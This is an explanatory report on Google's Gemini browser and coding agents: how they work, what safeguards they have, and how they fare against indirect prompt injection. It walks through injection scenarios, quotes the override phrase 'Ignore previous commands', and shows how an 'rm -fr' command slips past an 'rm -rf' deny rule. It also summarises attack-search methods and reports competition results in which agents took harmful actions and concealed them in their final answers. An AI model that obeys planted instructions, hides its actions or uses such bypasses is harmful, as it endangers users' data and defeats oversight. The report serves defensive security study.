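# Google's Gemini agents for browsers and code: Project Mariner, Jules, Gemini CLI and Computer Use

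## The four agents, how they work and what became of them

Project Mariner, Jules, Gemini CLI and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use are AI agents that Google released between December 2024 and October 2025. All four run on Gemini, Google's family of large language models. Mariner operated websites for its user. Jules and Gemini CLI write and change software. Computer Use is a model that other developers can use to build agents that click and type. By December 2026 Google had closed Mariner, cut off Gemini CLI for personal Google accounts and begun to wind down Jules. It now offers computer use as a tool within newer Gemini models.

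An agent, in this sense, is a language model that has tools and acts step by step towards a user's goal. For example, an agent can open an airline's site, fill in the dates and stop at the payment page, while a chatbot only explains how to book the flight. The agent can do this because it runs in a loop. The model receives the current state of the task and proposes an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next action.

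### One turn of the loop

*Computer use*, Google's guide for developers, gives an example of a single turn in which a user wants a return flight from San Francisco to Hawaii. The developer's program sends the model that request along with a screenshot of the browser. The model cannot click anything itself, so it sends back a function call, a short structured message that names an action and its settings. In this example, the action is a click at x=450, y=120, and a note explains that the purpose is to click the search box and type the destination. The reply may also include a safety verdict on the action.

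Those coordinates are not pixels. They refer to an imaginary grid, 1,000 units wide and 1,000 high, laid over the screen whatever its real size. The developer's program has to convert them. On a screen 1,440 pixels wide and 900 high:

- horizontal position: 450 ÷ 1,000 × 1,440 = 648
- vertical position: 120 ÷ 1,000 × 900 = 108

The program clicks pixel (648, 108), waits for the page to settle, then takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model with the address of the current page. If the click failed, the program also sends the error message. That completes one turn, and the next might be typing "Hawaii" into the box.

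With the grid, the developer doesn't have to give the model the screen size. On a 1,920-by-1,080 screen, the same proposal becomes pixel (864, 129) after the sample code rounds down. The grid loses a little precision, since one horizontal unit covers 1.44 pixels on the smaller screen, but this hardly matters for a button.

The turns continue until the model replies without proposing an action or something interrupts them. A sample program in Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool*, a parallel guide for business customers, also stops after ten turns so that a stuck agent cannot keep clicking indefinitely.

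This arrangement affects safety in two ways. Every action passes through the developer's code before it happens, so the code can block it. The model also gets its information about the page mainly from the screenshot, so anything visible on the page, whoever wrote it, can influence the model's next action.

Coding agents follow the same cycle with text instead of pictures. The state is the contents of some files or the output of the last command. An action is an edit or another command. If a test fails, the model reads the result as its next input.

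### Where each agent runs and what it can reach

Google introduced Project Mariner in December 2024 as a research prototype, a Chrome extension that worked inside the user's own browser, alongside any accounts open there. In May 2025 Google moved the work to virtual machines, which are simulated computers on its servers, each with its own browser. This freed the user's screen and let Mariner run several tasks at once. Google's help page for the later version, *How to use Project Mariner*, gives a limit of ten simultaneous tasks, such as filling a shopping cart or planning a trip. Users could watch a live view, pause the task or take over the controls. The extension remained available for teaching Mariner. A user recorded the screen while doing a task and talking through it, and Mariner turned the recording into a list of steps that the user could edit and run again. Only adult Google AI Ultra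 subscribers in the United States could use any of this.

The move to virtual machines separated Mariner from the files on the user's computer, but less so from the user's accounts. Google told users to supervise it closely when they had logged in to sites with sensitive data, which implies that the agent could act there.

Jules works on a copy of a software project. Developers usually keep a project in a repository, which stores its files and a record of every change to them. A user gives Jules access to a repository on the hosting service GitHub, describes a task, such as fixing a bug or updating a library, and leaves Jules to work on it. Korevec (2025), in *Build with Jules, your asynchronous coding agent*, contrasted Jules with assistants that complete a line of code while the programmer types. Google announced Jules in December 2024, opened a public beta in May 2025 and, according to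 its *Changelog* (2025), ended the beta on 6 August.

For each task, Jules starts a fresh virtual machine in Google's cloud, copies the repository into it and installs the software the project needs. It makes its changes, runs tests and opens a pull request, which is a proposal a person can review and merge into the main version. From June 2025, a user could start a task by putting the label "jules" on a bug report in GitHub.

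The virtual machine has an internet connection, and in August 2025 Google let Jules search the web for documentation and code samples without being asked. Google's *FAQ* for Jules warns users not to store passwords or access keys in a repository, and to treat the machine as cautiously as they would any shared computer. Users can choose which repositories Jules may open.

Google released Gemini CLI on 25 June 2025. CLI stands for command-line interface, and the tool runs in the terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. Mullen and Salva (2025), in *Gemini CLI*, described it as a "local utility". The program runs on the user's own machine, while the model runs on Google's servers. The program can read and change files, run commands, fetch web pages and connect to other tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to other software. Anyone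 with a personal Google account could make up to 1,000 requests a day for free.

A command in a terminal normally has all the rights of the person who typed it, so it can delete a folder of photographs or read a private key as easily as it can run a test. Sandboxes and confirmation steps limit this risk. A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach. The virtual machines of Mariner and Jules serve as sandboxes by design, but with a local tool somebody has to switch one on or build one. A confirmation step requires a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. Because constant approvals are tiresome, tools of this kind let the user keep an allow-list of commands that the agent may run without approval, though a long list removes much of the protection.

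Gemini CLI also has a headless mode for scripts and automation, in which no person is there to approve its actions. A project might use it to sort each new bug report as it arrives. Whoever sets this up has to decide beforehand which commands the agent may use, without knowing what the bug reports will contain.

Google released the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model on 7 October 2025. Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025) describes it as a specialised version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, available through an API, the interface by which one program sends requests to another. The model is a component rather than a finished product, so the developer supplies the browser, the machine it runs on and the code that does the clicking. Google tuned the model mainly for web browsers. It reported that the model also showed promise on phones but was not yet ready to control a desktop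 operating system.

The developer therefore decides what a Computer Use agent can reach. In a clean, sandboxed browser, the agent can reach public websites, and if the browser is logged in to the company's accounts, it can reach those accounts too. Google advises running the agent in a virtual machine, a container (a lighter kind of isolated environment) or a browser profile with few permissions, and suggests limiting it to a list of approved websites.

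The four products always overlapped to some degree. By October 2025, versions of the Computer Use model powered Mariner and some features of AI Mode, the conversational form of Google Search.

### Indirect prompt injection

All of these agents read material that their users did not write, which exposes them to indirect prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material such as a web page or a code file, hoping that an agent will read them and obey them as if its user had given them. The attack is indirect because the attacker leaves the instructions where an agent may find them instead of sending them to the agent.

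In a harmless example, a user asks a browser agent to compare three kettles. One shop's page ends with a line of pale grey text, with an instruction for any AI system summarising the page to end its answer with the word "pineapple". A human shopper would overlook or dismiss the line. The agent's screenshot includes it along with the prices, and the model has to recognise that the prices are information it needs and the line is an instruction it should ignore. If it follows the instruction, the user receives a sound comparison that ends in "pineapple".

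Nothing in the loop prevents the mistake. The user's request and the shop's text both reach the model as input, and the model has to infer how much authority each has. Conventional programs can often keep commands and data in separate channels, but a language model takes in both together. It has learned to respond to instructions wherever they occur, which also makes it useful.

The harm from a successful injection depends on what the agent can reach. If the pineapple were replaced with a request to forward the user's latest messages, an agent in a clean browser would have none to forward, but one logged in to the user's email would. In Jules, the same trick could work through a comment in a code file, putting at risk the copied repository, any keys left in it and the change that Jules proposes at the end. In Gemini CLI without a sandbox, the injected text could lead to a command running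 on the user's own computer.

Isolating an agent in a virtual machine protects the user's laptop from a bad command, but if the virtual machine holds a secret and has an internet connection, an agent that has been fooled can still send the secret out. A confirmation step could catch the attempt if someone is present and reads what they are approving, but headless mode runs without that person.

### Closures and the move to Antigravity

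Google shut down Mariner on 4 May 2026, about seventeen months after its debut. It moved the technology for working through websites into AI Mode and Gemini Agent, which carries out multi-step tasks for users of the Gemini app.

Google moved the programming tools to Antigravity, its programming platform, which it had launched in November 2025 with the Gemini 3 models as a code editor designed around agents. It expanded the platform at its developer conference in May 2026. The Next Web's *Antigravity turns into a full agentic development platform* (2026) lists a revamped desktop application, a new command-line tool and a kit for building custom agents. The command-line tool, Antigravity CLI, replaced Gemini CLI.

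Google moved Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI even though it counted millions of Gemini CLI users. According to Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI Into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026), Google said that programmers now wanted several agents to divide up a job, which required the terminal, the editor and the browser to share one underlying system. Antigravity CLI uses the same agent software as the desktop application, so an improvement to one reaches the other, and its agents can work in the background while the user carries on in the terminal. Google acknowledged that it did not match every feature of the old tool at first, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini CLI and Code Assist shut down for consumers this week*.

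On 18 June 2026 Gemini CLI stopped answering requests from free users and from personal subscribers to Google AI Pro and Ultra. Organisations with Standard or Enterprise licences for Gemini Code Assist, Google's wider coding assistant, kept their access and continued to get new models. So did anyone with a paid API key, which is billed by usage. Pro and Ultra subscribers lost access even though they pay, so it is not quite right to call the change a shutdown that spared those who pay, as the open-source software news site FOSS Force (2026) did.

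The switch also made the tool harder to inspect. Gemini CLI's licence lets anyone read, change and reuse its code, and at the launch Mullen and Salva said one benefit of this was that people could check the tool's security. Antigravity CLI is closed source, so outsiders can test how it behaves but cannot read the code that decides which commands need approval. Gemini CLI's code is still available, but a personal account no longer connects it to a model.

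Jules followed on 29 October 2026, when its team announced on X that the service would close gradually while its abilities moved into Antigravity. Europa Press' *Google anuncia el cierre de su agente de codificación Jules* (2026) quoted the team's description of Jules as an experiment in how asynchronous agents, which work while the user does something else, could help developers. Antigravity is to take over that remote background work and combine it with its own editor.

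Developers no longer need a specialised model for computer use. In late October 2026 Google listed four models that supported it: Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 3.8 Flash (the one it recommended), Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. All four are general-purpose models that offer computer use as one tool among several. The 2.5 Computer Use model was not on the list. The tool now works on phones and desktops as well as in browsers, whereas the 2.5 model was not ready for desktop control. As in 2025, the model proposes an action, and the developer's code carries it out on a machine that the developer has to secure.

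## The safeguards Google describes

Google applies two safeguards to a Computer Use agent before the developer's code does anything. Google trains the model to treat some actions as risky, and a separate check on Google's servers assesses each action the model proposes. The developer's program then has to act on the result.

### Computer Use, up to the final click

At the launch in October 2025, Google DeepMind named three risks that it had trained the model to handle: misuse by users, unexpected behaviour by the model, and prompt injection and scams on the web. The *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025), published the same day, puts prompt injection under misuse and lists the release of sensitive or harmful information as the third risk. Google wants the model to recognise high-stakes actions, such as making a purchase, downloading a file or sending a message for the user, and to follow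 the developer's instructions to ask first. Only the model enforces this, so an injected instruction that misdirects the model may also stop it from asking.

The check on Google's servers, which Google calls a per-step safety service, runs outside the model. In late October 2026, Google's documentation gave three possible verdicts on an action: allowed, needing confirmation or blocked. Seven policy categories help to determine when a person must approve:

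- payments, purchases and regulated goods
- changes to health, financial or government records
- emails, chat messages and drafts
- new accounts on websites
- changes to files, including sharing and deletion
- cookie banners and privacy prompts
- terms of service and contracts

Developers can switch off some of these categories. In Google's example, the developer switches off the category for file changes for an agent that archives old log files.

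Developers can also have Google screen screenshots for hidden instructions, such as "Ignore previous commands", and stop the agent when it finds one. This screening is off by default and requires Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite or a later model, so it doesn't work with the preview of Gemini 3 Flash. Several of Google's longer code samples turn it on, but the minimal starting example does not.

Suppose the user who was comparing kettles now asks the agent to buy one. The checks would work roughly like this:

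1. The developer's program sends a screenshot of the shop's page. If the developer has turned on screening, Google checks the picture for hidden instructions.
2. The model proposes clicking "Add to basket". The safety service will probably allow this, since the user can still empty the basket.
3. A cookie banner appears. It falls under one of the seven categories, so the user has to deal with it.
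4. The agent fills in the delivery address and reaches a box for accepting the shop's terms. The service asks for confirmation again.
5. The agent reaches "Confirm Purchase", where two safeguards should stop it. Google supplies a sample instruction that developers can give the model, telling it to complete the form and stop before the last, irreversible click. If the model ignores that instruction, the safety service should still catch the click as a payment.
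6. The developer's program asks the user. If the user agrees, the program clicks and reports the approval to Google.

The last step, getting the user's approval, depends on the developer. Google's sample function for it prints the reason for the pause and then returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for an answer. The function is a placeholder, and a comment in it says to prompt the user, but an agent that used the code unchanged would approve purchases without asking the user. According to the model card, Google's terms forbid developers to bypass a required confirmation. However, the developer's program sets the approval value that Google receives, so that value doesn't prove that a person agreed.

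Even a genuine confirmation applies only to the action the agent has paused before taking. If hidden text had steered the agent towards a more expensive kettle, the user would have to notice the price at the checkout to catch this.

### Browsing with Mariner and Gemini in Chrome

At Mariner's launch, Google said it was working to make the model prioritize the user's instructions over any that third parties had planted in a web page, a safeguard that depended on the model's own behavior.

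A year later Google published a much fuller design for Gemini in Chrome, the assistant in its browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) starts from the premise that the model planning the agent's actions is "inherently vulnerable" to indirect prompt injection because it has to read web pages. Google trains this model on known attacks. It also uses spotlighting, techniques that direct the model to strongly prefer user and system instructions over anything on the page.

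A second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each action the planning model proposes serves the user's stated goal. The Critic receives only metadata about the action, not the unfiltered page, so text on the page can't reach it directly. If the action doesn't serve the goal, the Critic vetoes it and returns the reason to the planning model, which can hand control back to the user after repeated failures. Without the page, however, the Critic can miss some manipulation. If a user wants a kettle and a hidden line on the page influences which one the agent proposes to buy, the Critic could still approve the purchase.

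The Agent Origin Sets safeguard limits which websites the agent can use. An origin is roughly a single website, identified by its protocol and domain name. Browsers already stop one site from reading another's data, but an agent working across several sites could carry data between them. In Google's design, Chrome therefore keeps two lists for each task, one of sites the agent may read and one of sites where it may also click and type.

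For example, a user might ask the agent to buy the ingredients for a recipe. The recipe site goes on the read-only list and the supermarket on the read-writable one. The user's email site is on neither list, so if a comment under the recipe tells the agent to open it, the agent cannot do so unless a gating function decides that the site is relevant to the task. The gating function does not see untrusted web content. Chrome can also withhold parts of a page that come from an unlisted site, such as an advert. The first version tracked only the read-writable list.

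A fixed rule in Chrome allows the model to generate only known, public web addresses. The rule is meant to stop a fooled agent from leaking information such as a password by opening a link that contains it.

Some confirmation steps also follow fixed rules. Chrome asks the user before the agent enters any site on a list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical portals, and before it signs in with a saved password. The model never sees the password. For purchases, payments and messages, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause", so a purchase could go through without a pause if the system doesn't recognise it.

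While the agent works, a classifier also checks every page it views for injected instructions. The developer of a Computer Use agent must opt in to an equivalent check. Google tests the whole design with automated attacks on the agent and offers outsiders up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach of its security boundaries.

### Coding with Gemini CLI and Jules

Gemini CLI's main safeguard is asking the user for approval before it does something risky. Google's *Policy engine*, as it stood in August 2026, sets out the defaults. The model can generally read files without approval, but the program asks before it writes a file or runs a shell (terminal) command. Ordinary code enforces this, so no text in a web page can make the program skip the approval step.

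Users can add their own rules to allow, deny or ask about particular commands, and the allow rules form the allow-list. When two rules conflict, the program gives each a score and applies the higher one:

score = base number + (priority ÷ 1,000)

The base number is 4 for a user's rule and 5 for an administrator's. A user's rule with a priority of 900 scores 4.9, so it loses to an administrator's rule with a priority of 20, which scores 5.02. A company can therefore set limits that its programmers can't override. Rules stored in a project folder had no effect in August 2026, so a team could not distribute stricter rules with its code.

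These rules match the text of a command, so they can miss a command that does the same thing but is written differently. Google's first example denies any command that begins "rm -rf", which deletes a folder and everything in it. "rm -fr" does the same but doesn't match the rule. The program would normally still ask before running it, but in "yolo" mode, which approves everything automatically, the command would run.

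In headless mode, the program denies any action it would otherwise ask the user to approve. This is a cautious default, but an injected instruction can still trigger any command the user has allowed in advance.

A project folder can be dangerous before the model has done anything, because it may contain settings that approve certain tools or connect the agent to an outside server. With workspace trust, the program shows the user what the folder contains and asks whether to trust it. If the user declines, the program ignores the folder's settings, makes no connections to outside tool servers and asks before every action. Google's *Trusted Folders* described this feature as off by default in August 2026. When it is on, a headless run in an untrusted folder stops with an error, although a single setting bypasses the check.

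Sandboxing is optional too. According to Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, also as it stood in August 2026, the default profile on a Mac lets the tool write only to the project folder, but it can still read files broadly and access the internet. An injected command could not damage files outside that folder, but it might read a private key and send it out. Stricter profiles limit reading and route internet traffic through a proxy, and users on any system can run the tool in a container. Google says sandboxing "reduces but doesn't eliminate all risks".

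Jules needs no such setup, because Google supplies the virtual machine. In the launch post of May 2025, Korevec also promised that Jules would show its plan before making changes and let the user alter it. But after the user approves the plan, Jules may search the web and find a documentation page with hidden instructions that the plan did not cover. The user can still catch the resulting changes in the pull request, but by then Jules may already have sent out secrets.

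### The objection from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre

On 8 December 2025, the day Google published its Chrome design, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In it, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, makes a case for what defences of this kind should prioritise. The paper discusses language models in general rather than Google's products.

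SQL injection is an old attack on databases in which someone types a command into a website form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. David C argues that a language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text. Training a model to prefer certain instructions, or labelling the untrusted parts, makes an attack harder but doesn't create a firm boundary, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

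David C's advice is to assume that an attacker will sometimes control the model, and to limit what the model can do with fixed rules that do not depend on a model's judgement. Google's layers differ a good deal by this standard:

| Layer | Who enforces it | Fixed limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Training and spotlighting | The model | No |
| Screening of pages and screenshots | Google's classifiers | No |
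| Computer Use safety verdicts | Google's servers judge, the developer's code obeys | No |
| User Alignment Critic | A separate Gemini model | No, but shielded from page text |
| Agent Origin Sets | Chrome | Partly: a model helps choose the sites |
| Sensitive-site list and address check | Chrome | Yes |
| Approved-site list for Computer Use | The developer's code | Yes |
| Approval rules in Gemini CLI | The program, with the user answering | Yes, until the user allows a command |
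| Workspace trust in Gemini CLI | The program, if the user turns it on | Yes, until the user trusts the folder |
| Sandbox in Gemini CLI | The user's computer, if the user turns it on | Yes |
| Plan approval in Jules | The user | No |
| Virtual machine in Jules | Google's servers | Yes |

Agent Origin Sets are the hardest to classify. Once Chrome has a list of allowed sites, it can enforce it even if the planning model has been fooled. But a variant of the Critic decides whether to add a new site, so an attacker who got a site past that model would expand the list. The design is still stronger than spotlighting, because the attacker has to get past a second model that hasn't read the malicious page.

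Screening is a weaker safeguard. David C is wary of filters for known bad content because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Google's classifier for Chrome looks for intent to manipulate the agent. This should catch more than a list of phrases would, but Parker accepts that it cannot flag everything.

The fixed limits on Computer Use and Gemini CLI are mostly optional, and someone other than Google has to set them up. Developers using Computer Use can do more than restrict the agent to approved websites. For instance, they can remove its click action and add a function that hands control to the user. These changes would make the agent safer, but it would need a lot of help.

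The main difficulty with the NCSC position, too, is that it makes agents less useful. David C recommends that when a model reads something from an outside party, its privileges should drop to that party's. If this rule were applied strictly, an agent that had just read a shop's public page would have only a stranger's rights, so it couldn't buy anything from the user's account. Google's designs give up some of that protection so that the agent can finish the job. David C answers that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. That seems right for bank transfers, but less clearly so for small purchases such as a kettle.

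### What the AI Agent Index records

The AI Agent Index, a survey of what developers publish about their agents, is the most systematic outside record of these disclosures. For the latest edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) filled in 45 fields on each of 30 agents, using public information up to 31 December 2025 and comments from the companies. They did not test the agents, and they found no public information for 135 of the 240 fields on safety, evaluation and social impact.

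The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page finds that only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is one of the four, but that credit is generous. Google's model card describes the kinds of testing Google did but gives no safety scores, and it relies on evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the general model underneath. Google also exempted the model from its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's process for assessing severe risks, arguing that the tool can only control browsers and phones.

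The Index's entry for Gemini CLI records the approval prompts and the restricted mode for untrusted folders. For safety evaluations, it refers to Google's model cards and gives the Computer Use card as an example, but that card covers a model for clicking through websites and has no results for a coding agent in a terminal. Users have to turn the sandbox on, but the entry gives the impression that sandboxing restricts every tool. It also lists no third-party testing and no known incidents, although researchers had published a flaw in Gemini CLI in July 2025.

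The AI Agent Index's entry for the Gemini assistant, *Gemini*, cites the Computer Use card under guardrails but omits the Chrome design, which Google had published about three weeks before the cut-off. The entry notes that Google uses external raters to look for weaknesses but does not name them. Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for only three of the 30 agents, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

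The AI Agent Index excludes agents that only write code, which would leave out Jules. Its previous edition had a *Mariner* entry, written soon after Mariner's debut, that listed the agent's guardrails as "Unknown" and its safety evaluations as "None".

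## What controlled tests measured

Task tests measure how often an agent finishes a job, such as finding a flight. Attack tests measure how often an agent obeys hidden instructions planted in the material it reads. An agent can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. When Google released Computer Use, it published detailed task scores but no attack results.

### How often the agents finish a task

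When Google introduced Mariner in December 2024, it reported that the agent had completed 83.5% of the tasks in WebVoyager, a benchmark of errands on real websites. The Computer Use model scored 88.9% in October 2025. The two scores may not cover the same tasks, so the increase may not reflect progress. WebVoyager originally had 643 tasks, but many have gone out of date, such as one that asks for flights on 17 February 2024. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025) explains that Google moved the dates forward and dropped the tasks that were still impossible, which left 559. Other developers drop different tasks, and Google itself warns that self-reported scores are hard to compare.

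Online-Mind2Web also tests agents on websites, but they must start at a specified site and may not use a search engine to switch to another. Google therefore turned off the model's search and direct-navigation actions. The model had one attempt at each task, and three people judged each attempt by majority vote. The benchmark's organisers then validated the results independently, so the 69.0% score is probably the most trustworthy of those Google reported for its own runs.

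AndroidWorld tests agents on phones. Google ran it on simulated Pixel 6 phones, removed eight browser actions, added three phone actions and wrote new instructions for the model.

Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for AI agents, tested Google's model and its rivals with identical software and prompts. Google published those results beside the others:

| Benchmark | Source of the score | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | OpenAI's agent |
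|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Self-reported | 88.9% | – | – | 87.0% |
| WebVoyager | Browserbase | 79.9% | 71.4% | 69.4% | 61.0% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Official leaderboard | 69.0% | – | – | 61.3% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Browserbase | 65.7% | 55.0% | 61.0% | 44.3% |
| AndroidWorld | Google DeepMind | 69.7% | 56.0% | 62.1% | – |

Google's model came first in every row, but the size of its lead depended heavily on the setup. On WebVoyager, it beat OpenAI's agent by 1.9 percentage points in the self-reported scores and by 18.9 points in Browserbase's test.

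Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than the older Sonnet 4 on Online-Mind2Web and AndroidWorld, yet Anthropic reported that it scored 61.4% on OSWorld, a test of desktop control, against 42.2% for Sonnet 4. One possible reason is that a setup that works well for one model can lower another's score.

In the launch post, Google DeepMind reported that the model was more than 70% accurate on Online-Mind2Web, with a latency of about 225 seconds, using Browserbase's setup. That accuracy is higher than both Online-Mind2Web scores in the model card from the same day, and Google does not explain the difference in the card or the accompanying notes on methods.

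These scores don't distinguish between types of failure. The judges for Online-Mind2Web decided whether the agent had followed the instructions and finished correctly. An agent that gave up and one that filled in the wrong form would both count as failures, though only the second might have done harm.

Newer Gemini models are much better at controlling a desktop, which the 2.5 model couldn't yet do. According to The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*, Gemini 3 Flash scored 65.1% on OSWorld and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 78.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78.7%, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 led with 83.4%. By August 2026, the best system on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official rankings, had reached 90.2%.

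### The missing safety numbers

The Computer Use model card has no comparable scores for safety. Google lists four types of evaluation: automated and human tests during training, attacks by specialist teams, assessments by people outside the development team, and a review before release. Instead of reporting the results for Computer Use, Google relies on evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lacks the extra training in clicking and typing. The card therefore doesn't show how often Computer Use asked before making a purchase or how often it followed hidden instructions.

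Google later trained Gemini 3.5 Flash specifically to resist prompt injection during computer use. *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash* (Quiros, 2026) announced the training but gave no attack success rate.

The adversarial robustness section of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) deals with jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological harm. Resistance to jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker and wants the model to break its rules, is poor evidence of resistance to indirect prompt injection, where the user is usually the victim.

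### Google DeepMind's attacks on its own models

Google DeepMind has published attack success rates for the Gemini models themselves. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar invitation. The conversation already contains private information, such as a passport number, and the email or invitation contains hidden instructions to send that information to the attacker. The attack succeeds only if Gemini makes a working function call containing the correct information.

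The attacker doesn't know the private data or the rest of the conversation, so the same text has to work on many different users. The best text is the one that gets the private data out in the largest share of conversations. Shi and colleagues searched for such texts automatically, then tried them on 500 conversations that the search had not used. The attack success rate is the share of those conversations in which the best text worked, so a rate of 99.8% means it worked in 499 of them.

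The tests used three methods to search for attacks. TAP tries many rewordings and has access only to Gemini's replies. In Actor-Critic, one model proposes wording and another suggests improvements. Beam Search adds random fragments of text and keeps those that make a leak more likely. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash with no defences, at least one method succeeded more than 70% of the time in every scenario. A highly successful attack could cost less than $10 to develop.

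Shi and colleagues then added eight defences to Gemini 2.0, one at a time, and attacked each in two ways. They first reused texts developed against the undefended model, then repeated the searches with the defence in place, which is called an adaptive attack. The adaptive attacks did at least as well as the reused texts in 16 of the 24 combinations of defence and search method. The reused texts did better in the other eight, possibly because the defence disrupted the search without making the model safer.

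Spotlighting, one of the eight defenses and later part of Google's Chrome design, made only a marginal difference, even against the reused texts. The most effective defense was a simple warning, placed after the untrusted material, telling Gemini not to reveal private information. In the calendar test, it held the adaptive TAP attack to a 10.8% success rate.

For Gemini 2.5, Google trained the model itself on successful attacks paired with safe responses. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar test shows whether the lesson carried over. These are the adaptive results for passport numbers, with no outside defences:

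| Test | Search method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues describe this as an average reduction of about 47%, but their table shows the average falling from roughly 89% to 42%, a drop of about 47 percentage points. But an attacker can choose the most effective method, and in the calendar test that method still worked almost every time.

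In an easier test, which used 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had run only this test.

Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 cut the worst calendar result from 94.6% to 6.2%, but it might also stop Gemini from sharing information when the user wants it to. Shi and colleagues suspect that the warning works well in their simple test, where the attacker needs only one extra function call, but may work less well against longer attacks. They also tested mostly with text rather than screenshots, and without the safeguards Google adds to its released products.

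They conclude that training is necessary but not enough. They suggest complementing it with CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) that treats the model as untrusted and puts the protection in the system around it. Britain's NCSC similarly advises assuming that an attacker will sometimes control the model.

### Attacks by outsiders

The largest independent test was a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. The models acted as agents that used software tools, wrote code or operated a screen. An attack generally succeeded only if it made the agent do something harmful and kept any sign of it out of the agent's final answer.

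Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate, 8.5% over 19,600 attempts. It took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in roughly half of those cases its answer also hid what had happened. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5% over 12,000 attempts. Attackers succeeded at least once against Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Opus in 13.

Gemini's weakest area was computer use, where the rate was 16.2%. This is the closest of these results to Google's Computer Use model, which is built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it isn't a test of that product. The organisers asked companies to turn off their external filters, and Computer Use had additional safety training.

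The 8.5% is not comparable with the 94.6% in Google's study, partly because Google tested the smaller Flash model. Shi and colleagues also measured how often their best attack worked, while the competition's figure counts every attempt, including failed experiments. A persistent attacker would do better than 8.5%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide.

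In other ways, the competition was easier for attackers than real life. They could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the measured rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

The ranking also calls for some caution because Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed the competition and advised on its design, while Google is not among the companies named as partners. However, contestants saw the models under random names, which makes favouritism a less likely explanation for the result. Gemini also ran with step-by-step reasoning on, while most of the other models ran with it off. This probably didn't put Gemini at a disadvantage, because reasoning seemed to help another model, Kimi K2, resist attacks in a later comparison.

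*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) was a smaller test of five models, including the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models had access to material such as emails, web pages, code repositories and group chats. The attackers' goals included stealing protected information and transferring cryptocurrency. Overall attack success rates ranged from 10.7% to 29.6%, depending on the model. Instructions planted in a group chat worked on every model.

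### Fixed tests and changing products

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, and 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not taken part. This is good evidence of progress against those attacks, but some of them came from people who had practised on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while none of the attackers had practised on Gemini 3 Pro. The drop in attack success rate that Google measured, from 92% to 18%, had the same problem, and new attacks then succeeded much more often.

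Chance also affects the results. Some attacks that had succeeded against a model failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model, so a single failure does not prove that a model is safe from that attack.

The models change quickly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists ten general-purpose Gemini models with newer cards than Computer Use, including three versions of Flash dated between July and September 2026. The software around the models changes too. According to *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026), Google has tightened the allow-list logic in Gemini CLI and patched related flaws, so an attack rate measured on an older version could be out of date even if the model stayed the same.

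In Computer Use, screening for hidden instructions is optional and developers can adjust some confirmation rules, so two developers can run the same model with different protection. A useful test of any of these products would therefore need to specify the model, software version and settings, and would need to be repeated with new attacks after each major change. Gray Swan AI hopes to repeat its competition every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models.

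## Security flaws and failures reported by outsiders

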